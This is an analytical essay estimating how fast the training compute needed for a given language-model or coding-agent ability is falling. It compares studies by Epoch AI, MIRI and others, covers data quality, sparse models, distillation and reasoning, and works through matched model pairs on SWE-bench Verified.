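Training a model on a page of advertising takes as much computation as training it on a page of well-explained code. If developers replace the advertising with the code, the model learns more from the same amount of computation.

Patel and Han (2026) measured this effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models on every combination of old and new methods and old and new text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked in popular Reddit posts. The 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. They used 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per training run and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

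At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These savings overlap, so the combined saving is less than their product of 44. Patel and Han estimate the joint improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

The result may not hold for much larger models. Small models have little capacity to waste, so they benefit most from careful filtering. Patel and Han think a large model might do better with more text of lower average quality. They also left out synthetic data, which is text written by other models, and did not test coding.

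The Qwen team did test synthetic data on code. Training on web pages that Qwen3-Coder-Next's teacher had rewritten as clean, structured text, instead of on the originals, raised scores on three tests of short programs:

| Test | Original pages | Rewritten pages |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| MultiPL-E | 36.0 | 48.4 |
| CRUXEval | 57.1 | 58.9 |

The team still kept most of the data natural, because too much synthetic text can make a model's answers less varied and the model harder to adapt to new tasks. It expanded the data from 92 programming languages to 370 and added about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories. Whole repositories helped more than separate files did, presumably because an agent has to understand how a project's files depend on one another.

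### Sparse models

The sparse Qwen3-Next took an estimated 26 times fewer operations to pre-train than the dense Qwen3-32B, because it has about 11 times fewer active parameters and was trained on 2.4 times fewer tokens. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Next nevertheless performed better.

We can't attribute the whole reduction in training compute to sparsity, because Qwen3-Next was also a newer model with other design changes. A sparse model usually learns somewhat less from each token than a dense model of the same total size, so one that does a tenth of the arithmetic per token usually needs more than a tenth of the training compute to reach the same score. Developers have to use some of the compute they save to train on more tokens or to train a larger model.

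Estimates of the compute saving at equal performance vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a twofold saving based on earlier studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this is too low. It cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at 10^20. In both cited papers, the saving grows with compute. Small open models are trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so their saving could be larger still, but these papers measure how well models predict text, not how well they repair software.

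Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models provide a rough check of how much compute sparsity saves on a coding benchmark. If Alibaba trained the sparse version, with 3 billion active parameters, on as many tokens as the dense 27-billion-parameter version, sparsity cut the training compute ninefold but lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.2 points. The saving at an equal score must then have been less than ninefold, though not necessarily much less.

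### More work at run time

A model can also make up for less training by doing more work on each task. It can reason at greater length, run more tests and correct more of its own mistakes. Its score therefore depends partly on the limits set on each attempt. With the same parameters, Mistral's Devstral Small 2 scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified when it was limited to 32,000 tokens of context, 59.1% with 64,000 and 68.0% with 256,000.

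Early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics questions as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times as much compute, according to an estimate listed by Epoch AI. These models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding agent, changed in a similar way when its attempts grew from 50 turns to 130.

The extra work is small compared with training unless people use the model on a very large scale. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, the 2.0 million tokens that Qwen3.8-27B used per task in Vals AI's tests took at most about

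2 × (27 × 10^9) × (2.0 × 10^6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP

Agents can reuse earlier calculations for text they have already read, so the true figure is probably lower. Even without that saving, the model could attempt more than 50 million tasks before using as much compute as its training, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that reaching a given benchmark score has become much cheaper for users. It would have become more expensive if developers had only exchanged training for run-time work. The study combined token prices with the number of tokens that models used on benchmarks, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. For open-weight models, it still fell about threefold a year after adjusting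 for cheaper hardware. The paper attributes this remaining decline to better algorithms, broadly defined to include data, distillation and sparsity.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Each token became cheaper, but the best models were larger or used many more tokens.

The evidence for coding is much weaker. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given score on SWE-bench Verified fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had only 13 data points. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices may not have fallen.

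They also asked how much of the rise in scores came from spending more at run time. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, record scores rose 48% faster than scores at a constant price. On SWE-bench Verified, they rose only 12% faster. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved coding without directly making each attempt more expensive. This explanation fits the shorter attempts of 2024 and 2025 better than it fits Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose attempts became much longer during training.

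### Algorithms, data or scale

Researchers disagree about how much of the reduction in training compute comes from new algorithms. An earlier statistical study by Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible, but with small models they could account for a reduction of less than 100-fold.

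In the first experiments, removing modern improvements one at a time from a model with 3.6 million parameters showed that most had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so four changes that together should have cut compute 3.55-fold cut it only 1.33-fold.

The team then looked for improvements whose benefit grows with compute. They defined the saving from an old algorithm to a new one as a function f, where C is the compute used with the old algorithm:

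training with the new algorithm on C / f(C) operations = the same performance as the old algorithm on C

If f is constant, the improvement helps everyone equally. If f grows with C, it helps large developers most. To measure f, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. Their models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. For runs from 10^16 FLOP upwards, they fitted a curve to the avoidable part of each model's prediction error:

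avoidable error = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The error of Transformers therefore falls faster as compute increases, and the two exponents imply that

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total compute saving of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameter count and the amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both save more as compute grows. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving is only about 20-fold.

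Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. Over such a long extrapolation, small errors in the exponents have a large effect on the result. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Ho still thinks the dependence on scale is real and explains part of the measured progress.

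However, it can't explain much of the record for coding agents. That record starts in late 2024, when the frontier models and the small open models were both almost certainly Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't account for the difference between them. Developers also knew by then how to balance parameters against text. The later models were large enough to benefit from scale, since training gpt-oss-20b took an estimated 3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 20 times the 2023 budget in the study. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. In their calculations, the same series of sparse Transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to dense Transformers.

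For the period since 2023, better data and training for specific tasks are more likely explanations. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that they were the main cause of recent progress. His best example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to larger datasets aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and he proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data. A year later, Patel and Han ran a small version of that experiment and found that newer data improved performance much more than newer designs did.

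Ho also gives data a large role, for two reasons. First, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. A tenfold improvement every year would make the later model a million times more efficient, and that is hard to explain by the modest differences in their design. Second, AI models kept improving in 2025 although training compute grew little, which scale can't explain.

The line between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition. A collection of executable coding tasks is data, but it was of little use for training until reinforcement learning worked well on language models. Reinforcement learning works only if earlier training has made the model good enough to succeed sometimes. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning therefore depends on scale too, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. The poor result for the 8-billion-parameter model also suggests that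 scale matters.

A rough calculation suggests that these causes could account for the whole difference in training compute between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gpt-oss-20b. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an estimated 70 times as much as gpt-oss-20b, which is sparse and reasons at length before it acts. If sparsity cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 7 and reasoning cut it by a factor of 10, together they would cut it by a factor of 20 to 70, before any gain from better data. The combined reduction is probably smaller, because the effects overlap and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have been sparse. But the true ratio between the two models' compute could be as low as 15.

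### How much depends on a stronger teacher

The best evidence comes from Qwen3-32B, because several teams trained it in different ways. Shen and colleagues list the following scores on SWE-bench Verified, all with the 32,000-token limit.

| Further training | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.4 |
| SWE-smith transcripts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (SkyRL-Agent) | None | 39.4 |
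| Reinforcement learning (DeepSWE-Preview) | None | 42.2 |
| SERA transcripts | GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6 |
| SERA transcripts | GLM-4.6 | 49.5 |

The best model trained without a teacher gained 17.8 points, and the best with a teacher gained 25.1. On this evidence, developers could get about 70% of the improvement without a teacher, though at a higher cost. The comparison covers only the last stage of training. If the pre-training data for Qwen3-32B included text written by stronger models, all six scores depend on teachers to some extent.

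A teacher model doesn't guarantee a large gain. The SWE-smith transcripts added 33 points to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but almost nothing to Qwen3-32B. Shen and colleagues found that the SWE-smith method suits the older model better. They also prefer open-weight teachers, because companies that sell access to closed models often hide the full reasoning, which is valuable training data.

The teacher need not be a frontier model either. GLM-4.5-Air scored 50.5% under the same limit, about 10 points less than GLM-4.6, but its student finished only 3 points behind GLM-4.6's student. The two students did equally well with small and medium amounts of data. GLM-4.6 was the better teacher only with larger amounts, where adding transcripts no longer improved GLM-4.5-Air's student.

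That levelling-off reflects the main limit of distillation, since students rarely do much better than their teachers. Shen and colleagues found a partial exception by training students on a single project. After training on 8,000 transcripts from Django, at a cost of $1,300, a student solved 52.2% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.2% for its teacher. The difference is within the margin of error, but a student trained on general transcripts could not match the teacher even with twice as many transcripts. Since nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from Django, a developer could use this method to raise a model's score without making it equally good on other software.

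Reinforcement learning can improve a student model further. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained with Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B as its teacher, then with reinforcement learning. It beat the teacher's competitive-programming rating by 300 points and its code-editing score by 5.8 percentage points, but scored about 2 points lower on a test of building complete applications. Part of its lead in competitive programming came from its base model, Qwen3-Next, which already rated 75 points above the teacher.

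The other savings depend on stronger models to different degrees. Sparse designs don't require one, nor does filtering web pages with a small classifier, but Alibaba used a much larger model to rewrite those pages. Developers can train a model to reason for longer using reinforcement learning alone, though training it on a stronger model's transcripts takes less compute.

Distillation affects when a small model can match a frontier score, as well as how much compute it needs. A student that learns only from a teacher's transcripts generally can't match that score until someone has trained a teacher at about that level. Reinforcement learning, better filtering and sparse designs don't require such a teacher, so they could lower the compute requirement even if nobody trained a larger model.

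## Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall for AI abilities in general

Barnett cites yearly reductions in required compute ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The threefold figure describes pre-training between 2012 and 2023, while the sixtyfold figure describes models released between 2023 and 2025 and comes from a different method. Researchers also use the phrase "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities, which causes some of the confusion about these estimates.

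### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

Suppose that reaching ability S takes C_old(S) FLOP with last year's methods and C_new(S) with this year's. The gain from better methods is

C_old(S) / C_new(S)

For catch-up, S is an ability that some model already had last year. Both training runs have taken place, so outsiders can compare their compute if the developers disclose enough. For progress at the frontier, S is the ability of this year's best model. Nobody trained a model that good with last year's methods, so researchers usually estimate C_old(S), the compute it would have taken, by training smaller models with those methods and extrapolating.

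If new methods cut compute by the same factor at every scale, the two gains would be equal. They differ partly because distillation helps developers catch up without advancing the frontier. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Distillation may let it reproduce its best model with less compute, but it has no stronger teacher model to help it train a better one with another 10^25 FLOP. Followers also catch up faster because they know the ability is achievable and may know roughly how the leader achieved it.

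Methods that work best in very large runs have the opposite effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which ability equals training compute T times algorithm quality A, but quality above A = T adds nothing. If developers stopped adding compute, ability would stall at T², however good the algorithms became. The paper adds that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms for small runs instead, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past rates may therefore be a poor guide to progress under a cap.

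The catch-up rate determines how long a cap keeps an existing ability out of reach. For an ability that no model has yet, frontier progress also matters.

### Fitting a statistical model

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted equations that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8× reduction per year (1.8× to 5.3×). When Ho recalculated the interval with newer data, it widened to between 1.5× and 64× per year.

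The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on this study for its estimate that compute requirements fall by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. But the study covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models and large-scale training on agent tasks, so it is better evidence of past progress than of the current rate. Methods improved and compute grew over the same years, so the study also has trouble separating their effects.

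*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers a later period, from 2023 to 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which the original GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To isolate k, they compared models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. To get the same ability from less compute, the higher b has to make up for the smaller logarithm, so the yearly reduction is

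exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The first two generations of Llama give reductions of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Other reasonable choices also change the result. Estimating k from all models with known compute, whatever their recipe, gives 2.7×, and a simple regression of ability on compute and release date gives 20×.

Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, because they wanted to measure progress at the frontier. Including them lowers the estimate slightly, to 5×, but outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled.

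The third statistical estimate is the closest to coding agents. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their model is

ln(time horizon) = constant + γ × ln(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the factor by which better methods multiply its effect. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, where methods hardly varied, they estimated γ at about 0.45. Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is growth of 3.3× a year. With that γ, A × C must have grown about 14-fold a year. If compute itself grew about fourfold, better methods supplied the remaining factor of roughly 3.5.

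That agrees with the authors' own estimate of 3.5× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9× to 37×), which includes gains from post-training that the 2024 study missed. But they took γ from only two model families and warn that it may not hold for others. The estimate also measures frontier progress, so it doesn't rule out faster catch-up progress.

### Following the model that needed the least compute

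The other method uses the minimum-compute curve for one level of ability directly. Researchers take the models that lowered the minimum and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time, and the slope gives the catch-up rate. This method doesn't assume anything about how ability depends on compute, but each line may be fitted to only a few models.

As a check, Ho and colleagues grouped models into ten overlapping bands of ability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found yearly compute reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. They consider the method unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold reduction continued every month, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

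Aaron Scher relied on the same method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He set thresholds at every fifth point of the index and fitted a line for each. Some of the results were as follows:

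| Index threshold | Models on the line | Period | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb to Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 2× |

The median across all the thresholds is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the slopes, choosing the weights by judgement and giving none to thresholds of 50 and above. This came to 57×, which he rounded to 60×. The threshold at 45 accounts for much of the gap between the average and the median. Without it, the same weights give about 25×, while the median stays at 16×.

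Scher weighed both figures alongside the earlier studies, and his own estimate of the catch-up rate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 200×.

### A check with two Qwen models

Scher tested the fast rate on two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, its compute was

1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

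Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model with about 3 billion active parameters, came out seven and a half months later. By Scher's estimate it took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much, and it did better on the benchmarks. The time that an elevenfold reduction should take depends on the yearly rate r:

months = 12 × ln(11) / ln(r)

At 57× a year it should take 7.1 months, at 16× 10.4 months, and at 3× more than two years. The pair therefore fits the fast estimate well and the old 3× rate badly.

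But only the newer model was allowed to reason at length. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, seven times as many as Qwen2.5-72B. When Scher compared the base models, before the newer one was trained to reason, their scores were very close, which is still an elevenfold saving in compute at about equal ability. Scher chose this pair partly because both models were among the most compute-efficient when they came out. They therefore show what a good developer achieved between two generations, and other pairs could give quite different rates.

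### The dispute over Scher's estimate

Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in the comments below the analysis that its results depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the next model to match either one would appear to save a lot of compute, even if it used ordinary methods.

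Grok 3 is an example of this. It was the first model in the data to reach 45 on the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 45 about a week later with far less estimated compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. OpenAI's o1 probably reached 45 before either of them, but it was missing from the data because Scher had no good estimate of its compute.

Scher replied with a leave-one-out test, in which he removed one model at a time, recalculated the minimum-compute curve, and fitted the line again. The estimate at the threshold of 10 was too unstable to use, since removing a single model could change it from 70× a year to 1.2× or to about 10 million×. At the other eight thresholds with enough models to test, the rate never fell below 7× a year. Removing both Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. Shah accepted that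 his claim was wrong, though he thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of two models and preferred the median.

He also argued that a method whose results range from 2× to 30,000× can't be trusted, especially when adding models with less certain compute estimates produces far more absurd rates. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but replied that even the low results were mostly above 3×, so the data were still evidence against the older estimate. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up, so by the end they disagreed mainly about how much higher the estimate should be.

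Shah also pointed out that later models benefit more from tuning to benchmarks and from leaked answers, and Scher accepted both points. Ho and colleagues had tried to measure the effect of tuning by comparing models' ability on benchmarks that leading developers report with their ability on benchmarks that developers ignore. They found an average advantage of 0.12 units on the reported benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. With k at 0.168, an advantage of that size would make a model look as if it had been trained with about twice the compute. If only the later model in a comparison had this advantage, the apparent saving would be about twice the real one. A doubling matters when the apparent saving is threefold, but it can't explain a sixtyfold saving.

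Scher and Shah disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher treated training a model to reason as an improvement in method like any other, and argued that the extra cost of running the model is usually small compared with the harm a dangerous model could do. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the whole cost of an ability, because users now pay part of that cost each time they run the model. Counting reasoning like other improvements, as Scher did, suits a compute cap, which limits only training. But a rate measured while developers were adopting reasoning may include a large one-time gain.

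Errors in the compute data also push the estimated rate upwards. The method selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so it tends to select models whose estimates are too low. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because of a few compute estimates he later judged to be wrong.

The data also leave out most post-training compute. Scher thinks it was below 10% of the pre-training total for nearly all the models he used, though not for Grok 4. As developers use more compute for post-training, leaving it out will make later models seem to need less training compute than they do.

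### What the estimates have in common

Some of the ranges in this table are confidence intervals, one is a personal judgement, and others run from the lowest to the highest result in a set of fits.

| Estimate | Period of the data | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
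| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 2023–2025 | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| MIRI, Scher's median | 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× |
| MIRI, Scher's overall guess | 2023–2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Review of earlier studies | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ho's best guess, published in February 2026, counts all training compute, including post-training. The range is an 80% interval, and he says the figures might change from one day to the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the organisation's work on the subject up to September 2026, has no newer overall estimate.

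Several estimates cluster around 3× to 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 study alongside Amodei's guess of about 4× a year and a threefold yearly fall in the price of running open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the price trend as confirmation of the pre-training rate. The confirmation is weak because the price of using a model can fall for reasons unrelated to its training compute. The interval for the price trend, 1.5× to 6.8×, is also too wide for the match to be strong evidence.

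Some evidence points to a slower rate. Parker Whitfill has criticised the 2024 study for assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Ho, correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given ability does vary between developers, by up to 61×, while the improvements they all share add up to only 7.5×. Over the same period, the compute used at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

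A 61× gap between companies can easily look like progress over time. If an inefficient developer reaches an ability first and an efficient one reaches it six months later, the compute required appears to fall steeply even if neither developer has improved. The catch-up rate is reliable only if the first model on the line used close to the least compute possible at the time.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated what score a model can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that most models with a given amount of compute fail to beat, then checked whether later generations exceeded it. On four of the six, the old curve still described the later models to within 2 percentage points.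 The curve kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a general tenfold yearly gain in compute efficiency. Part of the explanation may be that the curve describes strong models in general, whereas the catch-up rate depends only on the single most efficient one.

Efficiency gains also depend on the scale of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that only a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, of the gains Gundlach and colleagues traced between 2012 and 2023 helped small and large training runs equally. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled every 13 months for runs of 10^18 FLOP, instead of every 8. Training runs near a cap of 10^24 FLOP use a million times as much compute, so they should benefit much more, but nobody has measured by how much.

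Comparing two models trained with similar amounts of compute suggests a moderate rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho estimates from this pair that compute requirements fell by 2× to 5× a year. Most of the time between the two models came before the recent surge in post-training, so the rate since 2023 could well be higher.

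The most defensible single figure for catch-up since 2023 is around 10× a year. It is both the median from direct observation and Ho's best guess, and Scher's median is not far above it. A true rate of 3× or 30× would not surprise any of these researchers. The 57× average depends too much on one threshold to serve as a central estimate.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah also made testable forecasts. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In Scher's data, it scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Each predicted the least training compute that any model would use to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026.

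| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× |

Nobody can settle the forecasts by looking for a score of 65, because the index has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that version 3.0 was in use when they made them and version 4.3 when they fell due. The company had replaced many of the tests with harder ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Alibaba's sparse model from April 2026, shows the effect on a model that did not itself change:

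| Index version | In use | Score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 43.5 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | 32 |
| 4.3 | September to October 2026 | 18.2 |

The scores come from Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026), Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* and Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, the best model of any size scored 60, so a score of 65 had become much harder to reach than the forecasters intended.

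It is fairer to compare later models with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B easily beat it on version 4.0, where Design for Online's *DeepSeek* (2026) gives the DeepSeek model only 32.9. But that drop from 65.9 is suspiciously steep, because the highest scores fell by only 23 points, from 73 to 50, when version 4.0 arrived, according to The Decoder. If 65 on the old scale also fell by 23 points, the target would be 42. If it fell in proportion, the target would be 44.5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored between the two, so by this stricter standard it only roughly reached the target.

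Epoch AI's index of general ability offers a check that doesn't depend on these conversions. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model a score of 144, and Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the same score to Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from February 2026. So a model with 3 billion active parameters had probably caught up with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by February, and its successor had very probably done so by April.

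If Alibaba trained these models on 36 trillion tokens, each took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about twice Shah's central forecast and more than three times Scher's, but within both intervals. The minimum compute needed may be lower, because another model could have reached the same level with less before the deadline. The token count is also a guess. With 17 trillion tokens the total would equal Shah's forecast, and with 11 trillion it would equal Scher's. Both counts are plausible, since Alibaba used 15 trillion for Qwen3-Next. The outcome supports both forecasts, but it isn't enough to tell which was better.

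It also shows how much an annual rate depends on the dates chosen. Compute fell nearly 6×, from 3.8 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Over the full year of the forecast, that is a catch-up rate of about 6× a year. But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B matched the DeepSeek model on Epoch AI's index after less than five months, which gives a rate of about 75× a year. Because the minimum falls in steps, a rate measured up to the day of a step will be too high, and only a series of matches over several years can average this out.

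## The yearly rate of decline for coding-agent scores

The matched pairs on SWE-bench Verified suggest that the training compute needed for a given coding score has fallen by about 15× a year since late 2024. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3× to 60×. The range is wide because the compute estimates are poor and the lags are short, which magnifies every error.

### From one pair to a yearly rate

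Let C1 be the training compute of the frontier model, C2 that of the later model, and t the lag between them in years. If the compute requirement falls steadily, the catch-up rate is

r = (C1 / C2)^(1/t)

A rate of 1 means no change, and a rate below 1 means that the requirement rose.

Claude Sonnet 4 took an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Qwen3.5-27B took about 5.8 × 10^24 and came out nine months later, or 0.76 years. The rate is therefore

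r = (5.0 × 10^25 / 5.8 × 10^24)^(1/0.76) ≈ 8.6^1.31 ≈ 17

This estimate treats the two models as tied, although Qwen3.5-27B scored 72.4% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. Qwen's next model of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B, clearly beat Sonnet 4 with 77.2%. Its estimated compute is the same as Qwen3.5-27B's, but it came out eleven months after Sonnet 4, which lowers the rate to about 10× per year. Counting a shortfall of one or two tasks out of 500 as a tie therefore changes the estimated rate by a factor of 1.7.

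The compute estimates matter far more. Epoch AI's 90% band for a speculative figure such as Sonnet 4's is a factor of 31 either way, and a factor of 3 is reasonable for Qwen3.5-27B. If the two errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

log E = √((log 31)² + (log 3)²), so E ≈ 37

The ratio of 8.6 is therefore uncertain by a factor of 37. Converting it to a yearly rate raises both the ratio and its error to the power 1/t, so the error grows to 37^1.31, or about 115. The 90% range for the yearly rate is 0.15× to about 2,000×.

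Based on this pair alone, there is about a one in six chance that the compute requirement stayed the same or rose, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Anthropic probably spent at least as much compute on Sonnet 4 as on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If so, and if the estimate for the Qwen model is right, the ratio is at least 3.6 and the yearly rate is at least 5×. If Alibaba used three times as much compute as estimated, the minimum yearly rate drops to about 1.3×.

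### The other score levels

The evidence is better for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its reported cost lets us estimate its training compute to within about a factor of 3 either way. If the estimate for the later model has the same margin of error, the ratio of the two models' compute is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 instead of 37.

The first small open model to match it, KAT-Dev-32B, took about a third as much compute and came out seven months later:

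r = 3.0^(1/0.58) ≈ 7

The range is 0.5× to about 100×. Devstral Small 2 came out two and a half months after KAT-Dev-32B but used far less training compute, and the same calculation gives a yearly decline of 37×, with a range of 5× to 260×. The choice of later model therefore changes the estimated rate at this level fivefold, and only the range for Devstral Small 2 excludes 1×, which would mean no decline.

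The next table gives the first small open model to match or practically tie with the frontier model at each level.

| Pair | Compute ratio | Lag (years) | Yearly rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Devstral Small 1.1 | 17.5 | 0.72 | 54× | 6× to 470× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, KAT-Dev-32B | 3.0 | 0.58 | 7× | 0.5× to 100× |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3.5-27B | 8.6 | 0.76 | 17× | 0.15× to 2,000× |
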